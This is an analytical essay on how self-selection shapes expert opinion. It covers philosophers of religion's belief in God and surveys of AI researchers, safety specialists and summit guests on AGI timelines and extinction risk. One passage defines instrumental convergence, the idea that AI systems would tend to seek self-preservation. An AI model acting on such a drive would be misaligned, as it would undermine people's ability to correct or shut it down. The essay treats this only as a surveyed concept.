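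The usual figures for 2020 put theists at 78% of specialists and 17% of other philosophers, but they leave out everyone who chose neither theism nor atheism, such as agnostics. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay defending theism, includes those people and puts theists at 69.5% of specialists. For a fair comparison with the usual figures, the 2009 figures should leave them out too. Skeptic Ink's *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013) does this and reports that 21% of specialists and 87% of others were atheists, so 79% and 13% were theists.

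| Survey | Theists among specialists | Theists among other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers 2009, main sample | 72.3% | 11.6% |
| PhilPapers 2009, larger group | 69.3% | 13.2% |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, 802 philosophers | 73.1% | 23.9% |
| De Cruz's survey on religious disagreement, 518 philosophers | 60.5% | 15% |
| PhilPapers 2009, without "other" answers | 79% | 13% |
| PhilPapers 2020, without "other" answers | 78% | 17% |

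The views of philosophers of religion hardly changed between the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys. Among other philosophers, the share of theists rose from 13% to 17%. This is probably because the 2020 survey covered a wider range of departments, since the share of theists fell from 14.6% to 12.5% in departments like those surveyed in 2009.

In 2020, specialists and other philosophers differed more on this question than on any question outside the philosophy of religion. The next largest gap, on a question in metaphysics, was about 30 percentage points, half the size of this one. Astrobiologists, in contrast, were no more likely than other scientists to believe in life beyond Earth.

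Kraay's counts also show that theists were about 15 times as likely as atheists to work in the philosophy of religion. Of the 295 theists in the larger group, 70 (24%) worked in the field, compared with 20 of the 1,257 atheists (1.6%). These figures are based on people's beliefs at the time of the survey, and some of them may have believed something else when they joined the field.

### Why specialists chose the field

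De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion through a philosophy mailing list and blogs, and analysed the responses of 139 who answered all or nearly all of her questions. Of these, 85 were theists (80 of them Christians), 25 were atheists and 8 were agnostics. The others had less conventional beliefs, such as polytheism, or did not specify any.

She asked them why they had specialised in the philosophy of religion, and two coders sorted the answers, some of which gave several reasons. The most common reason was religious identity or experience, which 36% mentioned. Others included philosophical interest (33%), such as wanting to know whether God exists, and education (20%), such as an inspiring teacher. Religious identity, upbringing or both were named by 43.9%.

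Only 7.2% of respondents said they wanted to defend or spread their views, and De Cruz concludes that the field is not mainly about defending Christianity. But people can self-select into the field based on belief without wanting to defend or spread it. One respondent was a Catholic who found that questioning the faith deepened it, which is a reason to join that an atheist with no religious background would not have had.

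Belief also affects how some specialists work. Religion takes precedence over philosophy for 14.4% of them, while 6.5% put philosophy first. One of those who put religion first said he would "redo my sums" if philosophy contradicted the plain meaning of Scripture. An outsider learns almost nothing when a philosopher who puts religion first endorses theism.

### Who changed sides

People who accept these figures still disagree about what causes the gap. What's Wrong with the World (2009) argued that specialists favour theism because they have studied the arguments in depth and understand them best. Skeptic Ink suspected that specialists chose the career because they were already theists. In 2012, philosophers debated an earlier De Cruz survey online. Their main reason for not deferring to the specialists was self-selection and biased reasoning, according to exapologist (2012), in *Interesting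 Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey*.

De Cruz's study provides a test of these explanations. If new specialists were like other philosophers, with 17 theists in every 100, and studying the field then raised the number to 78, at least 61 of those 78 theists would have to be converts. In her sample, only 11 of the 85 theists (13%) said they had once been atheists or agnostics, so most of the gap comes from who joined the field.

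She reports that 17 people, or 12.2% of the whole sample, had gone from religious belief to non-belief, while 13, or 9.4%, had gone the other way. Of those who had lost their belief, 12 were atheists or agnostics at the time of the survey, and the other five presumably had views that fit neither label. If everyone else began on the side where they ended up, the numbers are as follows:

| | Theist at the time of the survey | Atheist or agnostic at the time of the survey | Total |
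|---|---|---|---|
| Began as a theist | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Began as an atheist or agnostic | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 33 | 118 |

The group began with 86 theists and ended with 85, so the headcount mostly reflects who entered and gives almost no information about what they learned. The people who changed sides are more informative because they have probably responded to something, whereas a lifelong believer who still believes after twenty years of study may have found good arguments or ignored all the bad ones. A later method for adjusting expert opinion uses such changes since entry.

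These 23 changes can seem to support either side. De Cruz compares people by their current views. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 used to be believers (36%), while only 13% of the theists used to be non-believers. This makes it look as if philosophy undermines faith. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, Rasmussen (2022) objects that this ignores how many theists there were to begin with. By his calculation, which *Arguments from Authority* (2021) repeats, 17 of 85 theists left theism (20%), while 13 of 33 non-theists adopted it (39%). He concludes that philosophers of religion are nearly twice as likely to move towards theism as away from it.

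Rasmussen is right to compare people by where they started, but he divides by the numbers of theists and non-theists at the time of the survey. With the starting numbers from the table, 12 of 86 theists stopped being theists (14%) and 11 of 32 non-theists became theists (34%). This strengthens his case, since the second rate is now about two and a half times the first.

However, many of the changes happened before people specialised. De Cruz notes that those who lost their faith often did so as undergraduates, and one respondent began to doubt while reading David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* in his second year. If people change sides before choosing a field, the survey will include most of those who became theists but few of those who stopped being theists.

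Imagine 1,000 theists and 1,000 non-theists who study philosophy, and suppose that arguments lead 10% of each group to change sides as undergraduates. Now suppose that 30% of those who graduate as theists specialise in philosophy of religion, but only 2% of those who graduate as non-theists do, a fifteenfold difference like the one in Kraay's counts. The field gets 270 lifelong theists, 30 converts to theism, 18 lifelong non-theists and 2 former theists. A survey of the field would find that 62% of the members who began as non-theists had changed sides, compared with 0.7% of those who began as theists. Rasmussen's comparison would therefore strongly favour theism, even though the arguments had persuaded equal numbers of students in each direction.

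A philosopher who later stops finding the arguments for God worth discussing may also move to another speciality and drop out of the next survey. Kraay mentions one fairly prominent departure that caused a stir. We would need to know when each person changed their mind, and what happened to those who left, to tell whether studying the philosophy of religion moves people towards theism or away from it.

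The answers are also self-reports, and De Cruz warns that philosophers may not notice everything that influenced them or may prefer to say that argument persuaded them. She therefore expects the survey to understate the role of upbringing and similar influences. People who read philosophy of religion blogs may also differ from colleagues who don't. About a fifth of the respondents described histories that do not fit into a table with two starting points, such as moving from agnosticism to atheism and back.

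De Cruz also cites experiments in which theist philosophers rated arguments for God's existence more highly than others did, while atheists rated arguments against it more highly. Kraay discusses a paper by Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols, who think such bias is widespread in the field, partly because it is often strongest in clever people with firm prior beliefs. Kraay finds their evidence from philosophers' writings unpersuasive. For instance, Draper and Nichols complain that many religious philosophers assert with great confidence that sin explains why some people don't believe in God. Kraay replies that two of the most prominent philosophers to discuss the idea, Alvin Plantinga and Peter van Inwagen, claim only that it may be true, for all we know. If Draper and Nichols are right about the bias, each specialist who changed sides overcame it, which makes a change of mind more informative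 than agreement.

### Whether a belief's origin is a reason to doubt it

Suppose a Christian philosopher learns from such a survey that she probably chose her field because of her upbringing. Philosophers disagree about whether she should become less confident that God exists. They call something an *irrelevant influence* on a belief if it helped cause the belief but has no bearing on its truth.

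The standard example is from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose account De Cruz quotes in *Religious Disagreement*. Cohen did his graduate work at Oxford instead of Harvard. At the time, most Oxford students accepted a distinction between sentences that are true because of their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Most Harvard students rejected it. Each group had heard one side's arguments from teachers they knew and admired. Cohen was disturbed to realise that he believed in the distinction partly because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to think it is sound.

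Roger White compares such cases to taking a pill that gives people a belief or its opposite at random. Someone who learned that a belief came from the pill could hardly go on trusting that belief. White also holds that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim, so when Oxford and Harvard students with the same evidence disagree, at least one group is making a mistake.

De Cruz replies that a belief caused by a pill would be isolated, while religious beliefs grow out of family, friends and many connected beliefs. This difference explains why people can't simply drop their religious beliefs, but it doesn't show that an upbringing is more likely than a pill to lead to the truth, since a false religion can also have a rich community and many connected beliefs.

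Miriam Schoenfield and Katia Vavova both think that people can sometimes rationally respond to the same evidence in different ways. Schoenfield judges a belief by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. Beliefs from childhood usually fit well, so people can often rationally keep them. De Cruz objects that a person who grew up believing that the Earth is a few thousand years old could then rationally keep believing it, as long as he rejected any science that conflicted with it.

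Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief if learning about its origin gives them a good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Cohen would have had such a reason if he had learned that Oxford's teachers were unreliable on questions of meaning. De Cruz applies this rule to her own results and concludes that self-selection alone doesn't require philosophers of religion to change their views. A Christian who entered the field because of her faith has no reason to distrust her philosophical work unless Christians are worse at philosophy.

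De Cruz is more worried about the views that hardly anyone in the field defends. Her sample included one Muslim and four Jewish philosophers, and most of the others were Christians or atheists. She compares philosophers of religion to a solver who chooses among three answers to a puzzle and then discovers that someone has torn out the pages with 27 more. Even a solver who had judged the three answers fairly should become less confident.

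De Cruz's verdict on self-selection concerns philosophers who can examine the arguments themselves, whereas an outsider may know only that 78% of specialists are theists. Each of those theists might have excellent reasons, but if most would have been theists anyway, their agreement gives the outsider only weak evidence that God exists. She recognises part of this problem when she warns that specialists who mainly meet like-minded colleagues can imagine a wider consensus than there is.

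Religious experience is a possible exception. If God exists and people sometimes perceive him, more people may have religious experiences than if he does not exist, and some of them may therefore join the field. This would be truth-tracking entry, so an outsider should give their decision to join some weight. But De Cruz notes that people in different religions, such as a Shinto priestess who senses the spirits of her shrine, report experiences that seem to support incompatible beliefs.

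### Lewis's case for deferring to experts

Someone who discounts a group of experts because of their origins needs a better source. Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should nearly always adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts, and give their own impression no more weight than that of one equally capable person. For example, if two equally good judges have discussed everything relevant, and one puts the chance that a tree is an oak at 80% and the other at 40%, an observer should say about 60%. The two judges should say the same, since neither has reason to think the other made the mistake.

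Lewis is suspicious of people who explain away expert opinion, and asks them, "How are you better?" Showing that economists have a poor record of prediction, for instance, does not help a critic whose own record is no better. If ideology biases economists, it may bias amateurs just as much. Even if only the experts are biased, they may still be more reliable overall because they know so much more. If one group of experts is untrustworthy, people should look for another before relying on their own opinion.

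Carl Shulman, whose test for inherited opinions compares applicants with students and graduates, asked Lewis to apply this approach to some difficult cases. Lewis gave theism a credence of about 0.1. He mostly discounted the public's widespread belief in God because people do not form it independently, and he mostly discounted the views of philosophers of religion because of selection on prior belief. He lowered his credence because more intelligent and better-informed people tend to be atheists, but some very capable thinkers are religious, which kept him from going much closer to zero.

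This is consistent with his own rules, since he replaced one group of experts with another instead of relying on his own judgment. De Cruz's results also support much of his discount. About as many of the specialists she surveyed started out as theists as are theists now, so the large number of theists among them should move an outsider very little. Discounting that number leaves the outsider with whatever credence in theism the other evidence supports, so it is not an argument for atheism.

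The figure of 0.1 therefore depends mainly on how Lewis weighs the other groups. Among philosophers outside the field who chose a side in 2020, 17% were theists. If those theists were 90% confident that God exists and the atheists 5% confident, their average credence would be about 19%. To get down to 10%, Lewis has to give atheists extra weight or assume they are more confident in their atheism than this. If he gave the specialists' opinion a likelihood ratio of even 2 in favour of theism, his 10% would become 18%.

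When groups of experts disagree, Lewis suggests also checking whether they talk to each other and, if so, which group tends to persuade the other. In the early 1940s, for instance, ordinary explosives experts would probably have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew it was possible. If the explosives experts changed their minds after talking to the physicists, an outsider should side with the physicists.

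The corresponding test would be whether philosophers from other specialities move towards theism when they study the arguments closely. De Cruz's 11 converts do not settle this, because some may have converted first and specialised later. A more informative study would follow philosophers who had to teach the subject for unrelated reasons, such as a colleague's retirement, and record their credences before and after. Until someone does this, Lewis has good grounds for ignoring the specialists' headcount but little evidence about how much their extra knowledge should count. He admits that adjustments for selection and independence let people fudge the answer towards what they already believed.

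### Selection into philosophy as a whole

Theists reply that the other philosophers are a selected group too. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that many students see philosophy as hostile to religion, so believers are less likely to continue with it. The philosophers who remain are mostly secular and teach courses that reflect their assumptions, which puts off the next generation of believers. *Arguments from Authority* adds that Christian philosophers can find work in churches and Christian colleges, where the 2009 survey was less likely to reach them. If these arguments are right, Lewis would have to discount both groups.

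Selection would not have to be extreme to explain why 17% of philosophers outside the philosophy of religion are theists. *Arguments from Authority* cites a survey in which 51% of scientists said they believed in God or a higher power and 41% said they did not. If potential philosophers have similar views and nobody changes sides later, non-believers would have to be about six times as likely as believers to enter philosophy to produce the 17% figure. That is a large difference, but theists are about 15 times as likely as atheists to work in the philosophy of religion. The comparison is rough because belief in a higher power is broader than theism and the surveys cover different countries.

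None of this shows that such selection happened. The profession could also be mostly atheist because its members found the arguments against God convincing, as some of De Cruz's respondents did. Applying Shulman's test to first-year philosophy students and their peers in other subjects would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The theists' reply also does not restore confidence in the specialists. If each figure mostly reflects who joined the group, neither 78% nor 17% is much evidence about whether God exists, and outsiders should stay closer to the credence they had before hearing either. Lewis accepts that this can happen. He says that modesty can offer only "a counsel of despair" where bias affects every group and none can be shown to be closer to the truth, and he does not think that outsiders who study the arguments themselves should expect to do better.

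## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety specialists

Several groups have answered surveys about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and prior belief affects who joins some of these groups more than others. A researcher can publish at a machine learning conference without any view on when machines will match people, but few would attend a summit on human extinction unless they thought extinction was a serious possibility. If selection on belief affects the answers, people at the summit should give earlier dates and higher risks than people at the conference.

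### The argument that AI experts lean early

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* is an early version of this argument. It assumes that a person's timeline estimate depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on things like general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and within the field, people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Experts would then expect human-level AI sooner than randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts. The argument applies more to personal judgments than to calculations that other people can check.

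AI Impacts tested this on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of AI predictions. (The institute, known as MIRI, studies the risks of advanced AI.) The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers expected it sooner than people outside the field, and futurists slightly sooner than AGI researchers. The samples were tiny. For the years since 2000, the collection has 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

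Selection would produce gaps in this direction, but AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise or wishful thinking could too. It still argues that the gaps are probably a rough upper limit on the bias, because several things could make insiders' dates earlier and few obvious ones could make them later. Part of the gap must also come from outsiders who lean late, but outsiders are so much more numerous that most of the shift should be among insiders. The earlier model of timeline estimates gave the same result for small fields.

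The gap between AGI researchers' estimates and outsiders' understates the selection effect if the researchers learn something that pushes their estimates later. For example, if selection makes their dates 30 years too early, and working on the problem then teaches them how hard it is and makes their dates 10 years later, the gap is 20 years but the selection effect is 30. AI Impacts says that expertise could push estimates earlier or later, so its use of the gap as an upper limit on the selection effect is only a reasonable guess.

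### One questionnaire for four groups

Polls from the 2000s seemed to show a large gap between AGI researchers and others, but their questions were about different things. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 people said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. At a 2009 AGI conference, 21 people gave even odds of AI doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

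Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, removed that problem by sending four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how good or bad such machines would be for humanity in the long run.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the response rate was 65% among people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford and 49% among those who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. It was 29% among the 100 most-cited living AI authors and 10% in a Greek association of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so people in the first two groups knew who was running the survey.

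The AGI group's median date was 2040, compared with 2048 for the philosophy group and 2050 for the other two. This difference of 8 to 10 years is about half the gap AI Impacts found. The groups differed more about the chance of an existential catastrophe. The average estimate was 24% in the AGI group, 18% in the philosophy group, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers.

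Many members of the philosophy group were critical of claims about easy progress in AI, and they expected advanced AI about as late as the two technical groups did. Yet they thought catastrophe was at least twice as likely as those groups did. A group can apparently attract people who worry about AI without attracting people who expect it soon, so the same correction will not work for estimates of both when advanced AI will arrive and how likely catastrophe is.

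Müller and Bostrom's overall figures, a median date of 2040 and an 18% chance of catastrophe, also depend on who replied. The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied. Weighting each group by its share of the invitations would lower the estimated chance of catastrophe to about 12%.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who considered the idea of advanced AI confused would not answer their questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called it "biased" and "a waste of time". To find out what such people believed, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy group and the most-cited authors and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, two of them from the most-cited group, who expected advanced AI about 25 years sooner than that group's median. The third,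 from the philosophy group, gave a date later than that group's median.

Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected AI later than respondents did, but said the sample was too small for confidence. It may also have missed the skeptics they were looking for, since 25 of the 28 people they asked again still did not answer, and someone as hostile as Dreyfus would probably have been among those 25.

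### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016, is the largest of these surveys to ask for dates and probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the October 2023 round. Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered.

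The survey asked some respondents when machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. It asked others, chosen at random, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

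The answers about danger contain a similar oddity. One randomly chosen group gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group gave a median probability of 10% that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause this, although losing control is only one way AI could do so.

Even the form of a question about dates made a large difference. Some people named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others gave the chance for fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their combined forecast reached 50% only after 34 years. This 17-year gap is nearly as large as the two decades that AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

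Grace ran another round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when she answered the survey's critics in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions were different and the respondents may have been too.

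### Whether worried researchers answered more often

Critics suspect that the median was 5% because worried researchers were keener to answer. To prevent this, Grace and colleagues mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. They also offered everyone $50, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate substantially.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to the critics, covers several ways the sample could still be skewed. Unconcerned people might have given up when they reached the questions about extinction, but 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least concerned, and another 5% of equally unconcerned people had skipped the question, the median answer would still be 5%. Others might have opened the survey, seen what it was about and left. About 15% of those who opened it did leave without answering, but they could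 have seen only three pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

Grace's team also looked up details of people who had not responded. Women answered at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia answered at 84% of the average rate. They expected advanced AI sooner and thought it more dangerous, so a fully representative sample of countries would have made the results slightly more alarming.

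The best evidence comes from respondents who had at most discussed the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a few times, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about it. Their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal, which limits how many could have been AI safety researchers.

This makes it very unlikely that worried researchers responded at a far higher rate than others, but a much smaller bias could still move the median. When the survey asked everyone about "extremely bad" outcomes, 58% gave them a chance of at least 5%. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, with response rates of about 17% and 13%, they would be only half of all the researchers contacted, and the corrected median would be just under 5%. The difference between women's response rate and the average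 was larger than that. Such a bias could exist even among people who had never thought about the topic, for instance if gloomy people like answering surveys. Only a much stronger bias could account for all of the worry in the results.

These tests all concern who answered the survey, but selection on belief may have happened years earlier, when people chose their careers. Respondents who had thought little about AI risk are helpful here too, because they can hardly have gone into AI out of fear of it. But some people who feared AI may have decided not to help build it, which would make the remaining researchers less worried than the pool they came from. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. They may have learned something, or they may have thought more about the risk because they were already worried.

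Other critics object to what the survey asked. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a larger survey in which over 4,000 AI researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that researchers are not particularly concerned about an existential threat. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people contacted answered the UCL survey. The two surveys may not conflict, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation. In Grace's survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

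Critics have also asked whether people who write "5%" mean something far smaller. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they saw the odds of other unlikely events before answering. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them in this survey.

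### From thousands of forecasts to one date

A forecast such as 2047 also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024). He was confident that using more flexible curves was an improvement, but it made almost no difference. Using the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean made a large difference, but he had very low confidence that this was better.

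The choice between the mean and the median matters when some beliefs are overrepresented, because selection shifts the mean gradually but can leave the median unchanged until it suddenly jumps. Suppose 30 researchers in a pool of 100 think advanced AI is 90% likely by 2050, and the other 70 think it is 10% likely. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. If the first group is twice as likely to end up in the survey, the mean rises to 47%, while the median stays at 10%. If the first group is two and a half times as likely, it becomes the majority of respondents, and the median jumps to 90%.

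### Safety researchers and summit guests

*Thousands of AI Authors* included too few AI safety researchers to show much about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* directly compares them with other AI researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

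Field asked people to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. The statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI averaged 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry, but 1.57 among safety researchers. Safety researchers also agreed more that existing methods could produce AGI (3.57, against 2.40 for academics). But the safety researchers' published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so it looks as if only seven of them rated the statements.

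The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risks should start with such basic concepts. That would help if people are unconcerned because they haven't heard the arguments. But people who already find AI worrying are also more likely to read about it, and we can't tell from a single survey whether the concern or the knowledge came first.

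*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers a much more strongly selected group. In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk, answered questions before the event, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for an even chance of AGI, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

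The ranges are more striking than the averages. Nobody at the summit put the risk below 5%, which is the median among AI authors, and nobody put AGI later than 2045. The middle half of the summit's dates fell between 2031 and 2036. According to a commenter on the survey, the middle half of the AI authors' dates ran from about 2045 to sometime after 2120. A cutoff on belief would produce this pattern, as it did in the earlier model. Another commenter thought the summit's answers varied less because "more than 90% of jobs" was a clearer question than "all tasks".

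The survey's organisers say the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. A critic went further and said the invitations favoured one circle of like-minded people, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. He also complained that the organisers had sent guests essays by central members of that circle. An organiser accepted that the guests were selected for their views, but replied that many had probably answered the survey before reading the essays.

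It isn't clear which way such invitations would move the estimates. titotal pointed out in the discussion that people who worry about AI's present harms and think AGI is far off usually call themselves AI ethicists and probably wouldn't come. But another commenter listed groups missing from the critic's description of the guests, including the circle around Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. People in that circle are probably more worried than the average guest.

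### Comparing the groups

The table starts with groups where belief about advanced AI probably had little to do with membership and ends with groups where it mattered most. For Müller and Bostrom's groups, the risk is the average chance of an existential catastrophe if advanced AI is built.

| Group | How people got into the sample | Answers | Timing: question and answer | Risk: question and answer |
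|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek AI association, 2013 (Müller and Bostrom) | Published research | 26 of about 250 | Even chance that AI can do most professions: 2050 | Existential catastrophe: 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 (same survey) | Citations | 29 of 100 | Same: 2050 | Same: 8% |
| AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Published at one of six venues | 2,778 of 18,459 | Even chance that AI can do all tasks: 2047; all occupations: 2116 | AI causes extinction or similar: median 5% |
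| Academics, 2025 (Field) | Mostly conference papers | 111 of 1,090 in all groups | "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about": 3.18 out of 5 | Catastrophic risks are overstated: 3.27 out of 5 |
| Philosophy of AI conference, 2012 (Müller and Bostrom) | Attended | 43 of 88 | Most professions: 2048 | Existential catastrophe: 18% |
| AGI conferences, 2012 (same survey) | Attended | 72 of 111 | Same: 2040 | Same: 24% |
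| Safety researchers, 2025 (Field) | Mostly one AI safety fellowship | Apparently 7 | Same statement as academics: 1.86 | Same statement as academics: 1.57 |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Invitation | 59 | Even chance that AI can do over 90% of jobs: 2033 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause: median 25% |

Both kinds of estimate mostly change in the direction one would expect from selection on belief. But the surveys also differ in wording and date, and the more strongly selected groups have usually spent more time on the subject.

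Timeline forecasts depend heavily on when the survey was run. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of Grace's survey, a little over a year apart, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, among the same kind of researchers. The summit's guests answered more than two years after the 2023 round, and their forecast was only 14 years earlier than that round's, so AI authors might well have reached the same forecast by then. Grace and colleagues also note that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025.

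Some people outside AI research now expect AGI soon as well. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of the national security professionals in a 2026 survey expected AGI-like systems within a few years. However, 93% of them had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*.

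The selection effect would look larger if the summit's forecast were compared with Grace's forecast for occupations, which was 2116. The gap would then be 83 years instead of 14. The summit's definition of AGI closely follows the wording of Grace's question about occupations, but it covers 90% of jobs instead of all of them. Some of the gap must come from this difference, because the last few jobs may take much longer to automate. Nobody has put both questions to the same people, so we don't know how much.

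The passage of time is a poorer explanation for the difference in risk estimates. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three published rounds of Grace's survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date moved much closer. Wording is a better candidate. The summit's question covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, and some guests counted futures they did not consider bad as "disempowerment". One guest put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

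The summit's median of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, while the AI authors' 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so the summit's odds are about 6.3 times as high. If the broader question doubled the guests' odds, a factor of about 3.2 remains unexplained. The guests might have joined the field with the same odds as AI authors and then seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.2. They might have joined with odds 3.2 times as high and learned nothing that changed them. Or they might have joined with odds 6.3 times as high and then seen reassuring evidence that halved them. The survey results would be the same in all three cases. If joining the field is not itself evidence of danger, an outsider should raise their own estimate in the first case, keep it the same in the second and lower it in the third.

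A survey from Harvard suggests that people can give high estimates without much specialist learning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question very close to Grace's to people who had come to a public event about AI risk. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI authors and 34% for the summit's guests. Most of the audience had presumably studied the subject far less than the guests had. The paper lists self-selection as a likely reason for the gap, along with the later date, slightly different wording and broad answer ranges. Selection alone can therefore probably produce figures like the summit's, though the guests may still have good reasons for theirs.

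Shulman's test, which starts with applicants' beliefs, would help separate selection from learning here. The fellowship that supplied most of Field's safety researchers could run it cheaply by asking all applicants for their estimates when they apply and again a year later, whether or not they were accepted.

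## Scored forecasts from groups with different entry filters

Surveys can't show whether people who expect advanced AI soon are right, because most of the events in the surveys haven't happened yet. Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. If insiders' early dates came only from selection on belief, and the whole pool insiders were selected from judged AI well, forecasters who qualified for unrelated reasons should have predicted AI progress better than insiders did.

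### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. A *superforecaster* is a person chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, whose questions were mostly about politics and economics over the next two years. Opinions about AI had little to do with who qualified as one.

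The experts were selected differently. They volunteered, and the organisers used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. Most studied one of the threats at a university, research lab or think tank. Readers quoted some details from the full report in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to the report, the experts who signed up did not represent their fields, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader guessed that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas.

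The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people first made forecasts alone and then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the merged teams debated before everyone forecast again. Participants could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts.

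The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, so the AI experts' odds were about eight times as high. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the AI experts' median date for an AI that could pass four demanding tests was 2046, while the superforecasters' was 2060. Only nine AI experts answered that question.

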